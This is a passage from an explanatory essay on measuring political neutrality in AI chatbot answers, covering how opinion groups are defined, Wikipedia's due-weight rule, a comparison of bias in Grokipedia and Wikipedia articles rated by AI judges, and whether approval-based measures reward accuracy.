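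If developers trained on such ratings, activists could learn to withhold approval until the answers moved toward their side. There was little sign of either problem in Stray and colleagues' study, where the average gap for the balanced answer was only 0.01. But nobody in the study expected their rating to change a product.

### Who counts as a side

Both measures depend on how researchers divide people into groups. Poole-Dayan et al. and Stray et al. both asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Poole-Dayan et al. found six viewpoints, while Stray et al. had participants choose between two. In the second study, someone who wanted more background checks but no bans would have had to pick a side, and their approval would have counted as that side's.

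Sorting people by issue is still better than sorting them by party. In Stray and colleagues' data, most participants took the liberal side on some of the four issues and the conservative side on others. Opinions about labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the general division between left and right.

The researchers suggest that a program could find the sides from the distribution of opinion. A method called proportionally representative clustering chooses a fixed number of positions, k, to represent a population of n people. It guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people with similar views. With four positions, a group would need to make up at least a quarter of the population. To guarantee a place to the 9% of Americans who think the measles vaccine is unsafe, the program would have to choose at least 12 positions, which is too many for a readable answer.

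This rule includes a view if enough people hold it, regardless of how good its arguments are. It would presumably have excluded the views of the first campaigners for women's right to vote, and it would include a popular view that was cruel or dangerous. Stray and colleagues accept including most such popular views, arguing that a view with many supporters is no longer fringe and that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy itself. They exclude incitement to imminent violence.

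### How much weight a fringe view gets

Whoever includes a view in an answer must also decide how much weight to give it. Wikipedia's "due weight" rule requires articles to represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, regardless of how many members of the public hold them. An article about the Earth therefore does not have to mention people who think it is flat.

The measures treat the same minority differently. Under due weight, doubts about the safety of the measles vaccine would get almost no space in a medical article. The weighted OvertonScore would give them a weight of about 9%, the share of people who hold them. Under maximum equal approval, if the sceptics were one of two sides, their average approval would matter as much as that of the other 91%. Stray and colleagues see this extra influence as protection for minorities, who often have less power. They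 also note that a developer could aim for approval in proportion to each side's size.

Due weight avoids giving a small group so much influence, but it depends on judgments about which sources are reliable, and Sanger objects to those judgments. Elon Musk makes a similar complaint about Wikipedia's reliance on established media. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by Grok, as a more neutral alternative.

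*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four AI models rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). They used a definition of neutrality, adapted from Wikipedia's, that required an article to present significant viewpoints proportionally and not to exaggerate fringe views.

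The judges rated Grokipedia articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia articles 30% of the time. All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and more critical of those from parties that support equality for gay and transgender people. Wikipedia's articles were slightly more favorable to politicians from parties that support such equality or are open to immigration. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in the ratings of Grokipedia but only 6% for Wikipedia.

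When Vlahos and colleagues repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles without Wikipedia's own definition, which might seem to favour Wikipedia, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. But all four judges were presumably trained on Wikipedia, so their ratings may still reflect its idea of which views are significant. No human judges checked the ratings.

The judges also applied the same definition very differently, with Claude calling 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. A rule of due weight evidently depends heavily on the judgment of whoever applies it. Asking each politician's supporters and opponents to rate the articles would test whether both sides felt fairly represented, but not whether the articles were true.

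### Whether approval tracks truth

Stray and colleagues chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Their results therefore do not show that people approve of accurate answers. They hypothesise that readers' objections to misleading arguments will push answers towards accuracy, but leave the question to future research. Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines closely matched expert judgment, which offers some support for the idea.

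However, readers may also object to the truth. Suppose a chatbot could give only two answers about the measles vaccine. One is that the vaccine is safe, which scores 0.9 with people who trust it and 0.2 with people who don't. The other is that experts are divided, which scores 0.5 with both groups. Neither answer is better for both groups, so both are on the Pareto frontier. The first has a gap of 0.7 and the second has none, so maximum equal approval selects the false claim that experts are divided.

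An error that both sides share is even harder to catch, because both can approve of an answer that repeats it. In the experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the economists' view, people from both parties started with beliefs that most economists reject.

Stray and colleagues reply that most real controversies involve values, and that many apparent disputes about facts are about which sources to trust. That is often true, but an AI still shouldn't say "experts are divided" when they are not.

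A developer could avoid this result by ruling out inaccurate answers first and looking for maximum equal approval only among the rest. On the measles question, the chatbot would have to say that the vaccine is safe, but it could still choose an accurate explanation that sceptics found respectful and complete. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which true facts to include, and approval would help with that choice. If opponents of a carbon tax complained that an answer never mentioned the cost to poor households, the developer would learn that it had left out a fact that mattered to them.

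But people cannot object to the omission of facts they have never heard of. The voter who received the incomplete list of a senator's votes on veterans might well have approved of it. Her approval would mean more if she had seen all eight votes before rating the list.
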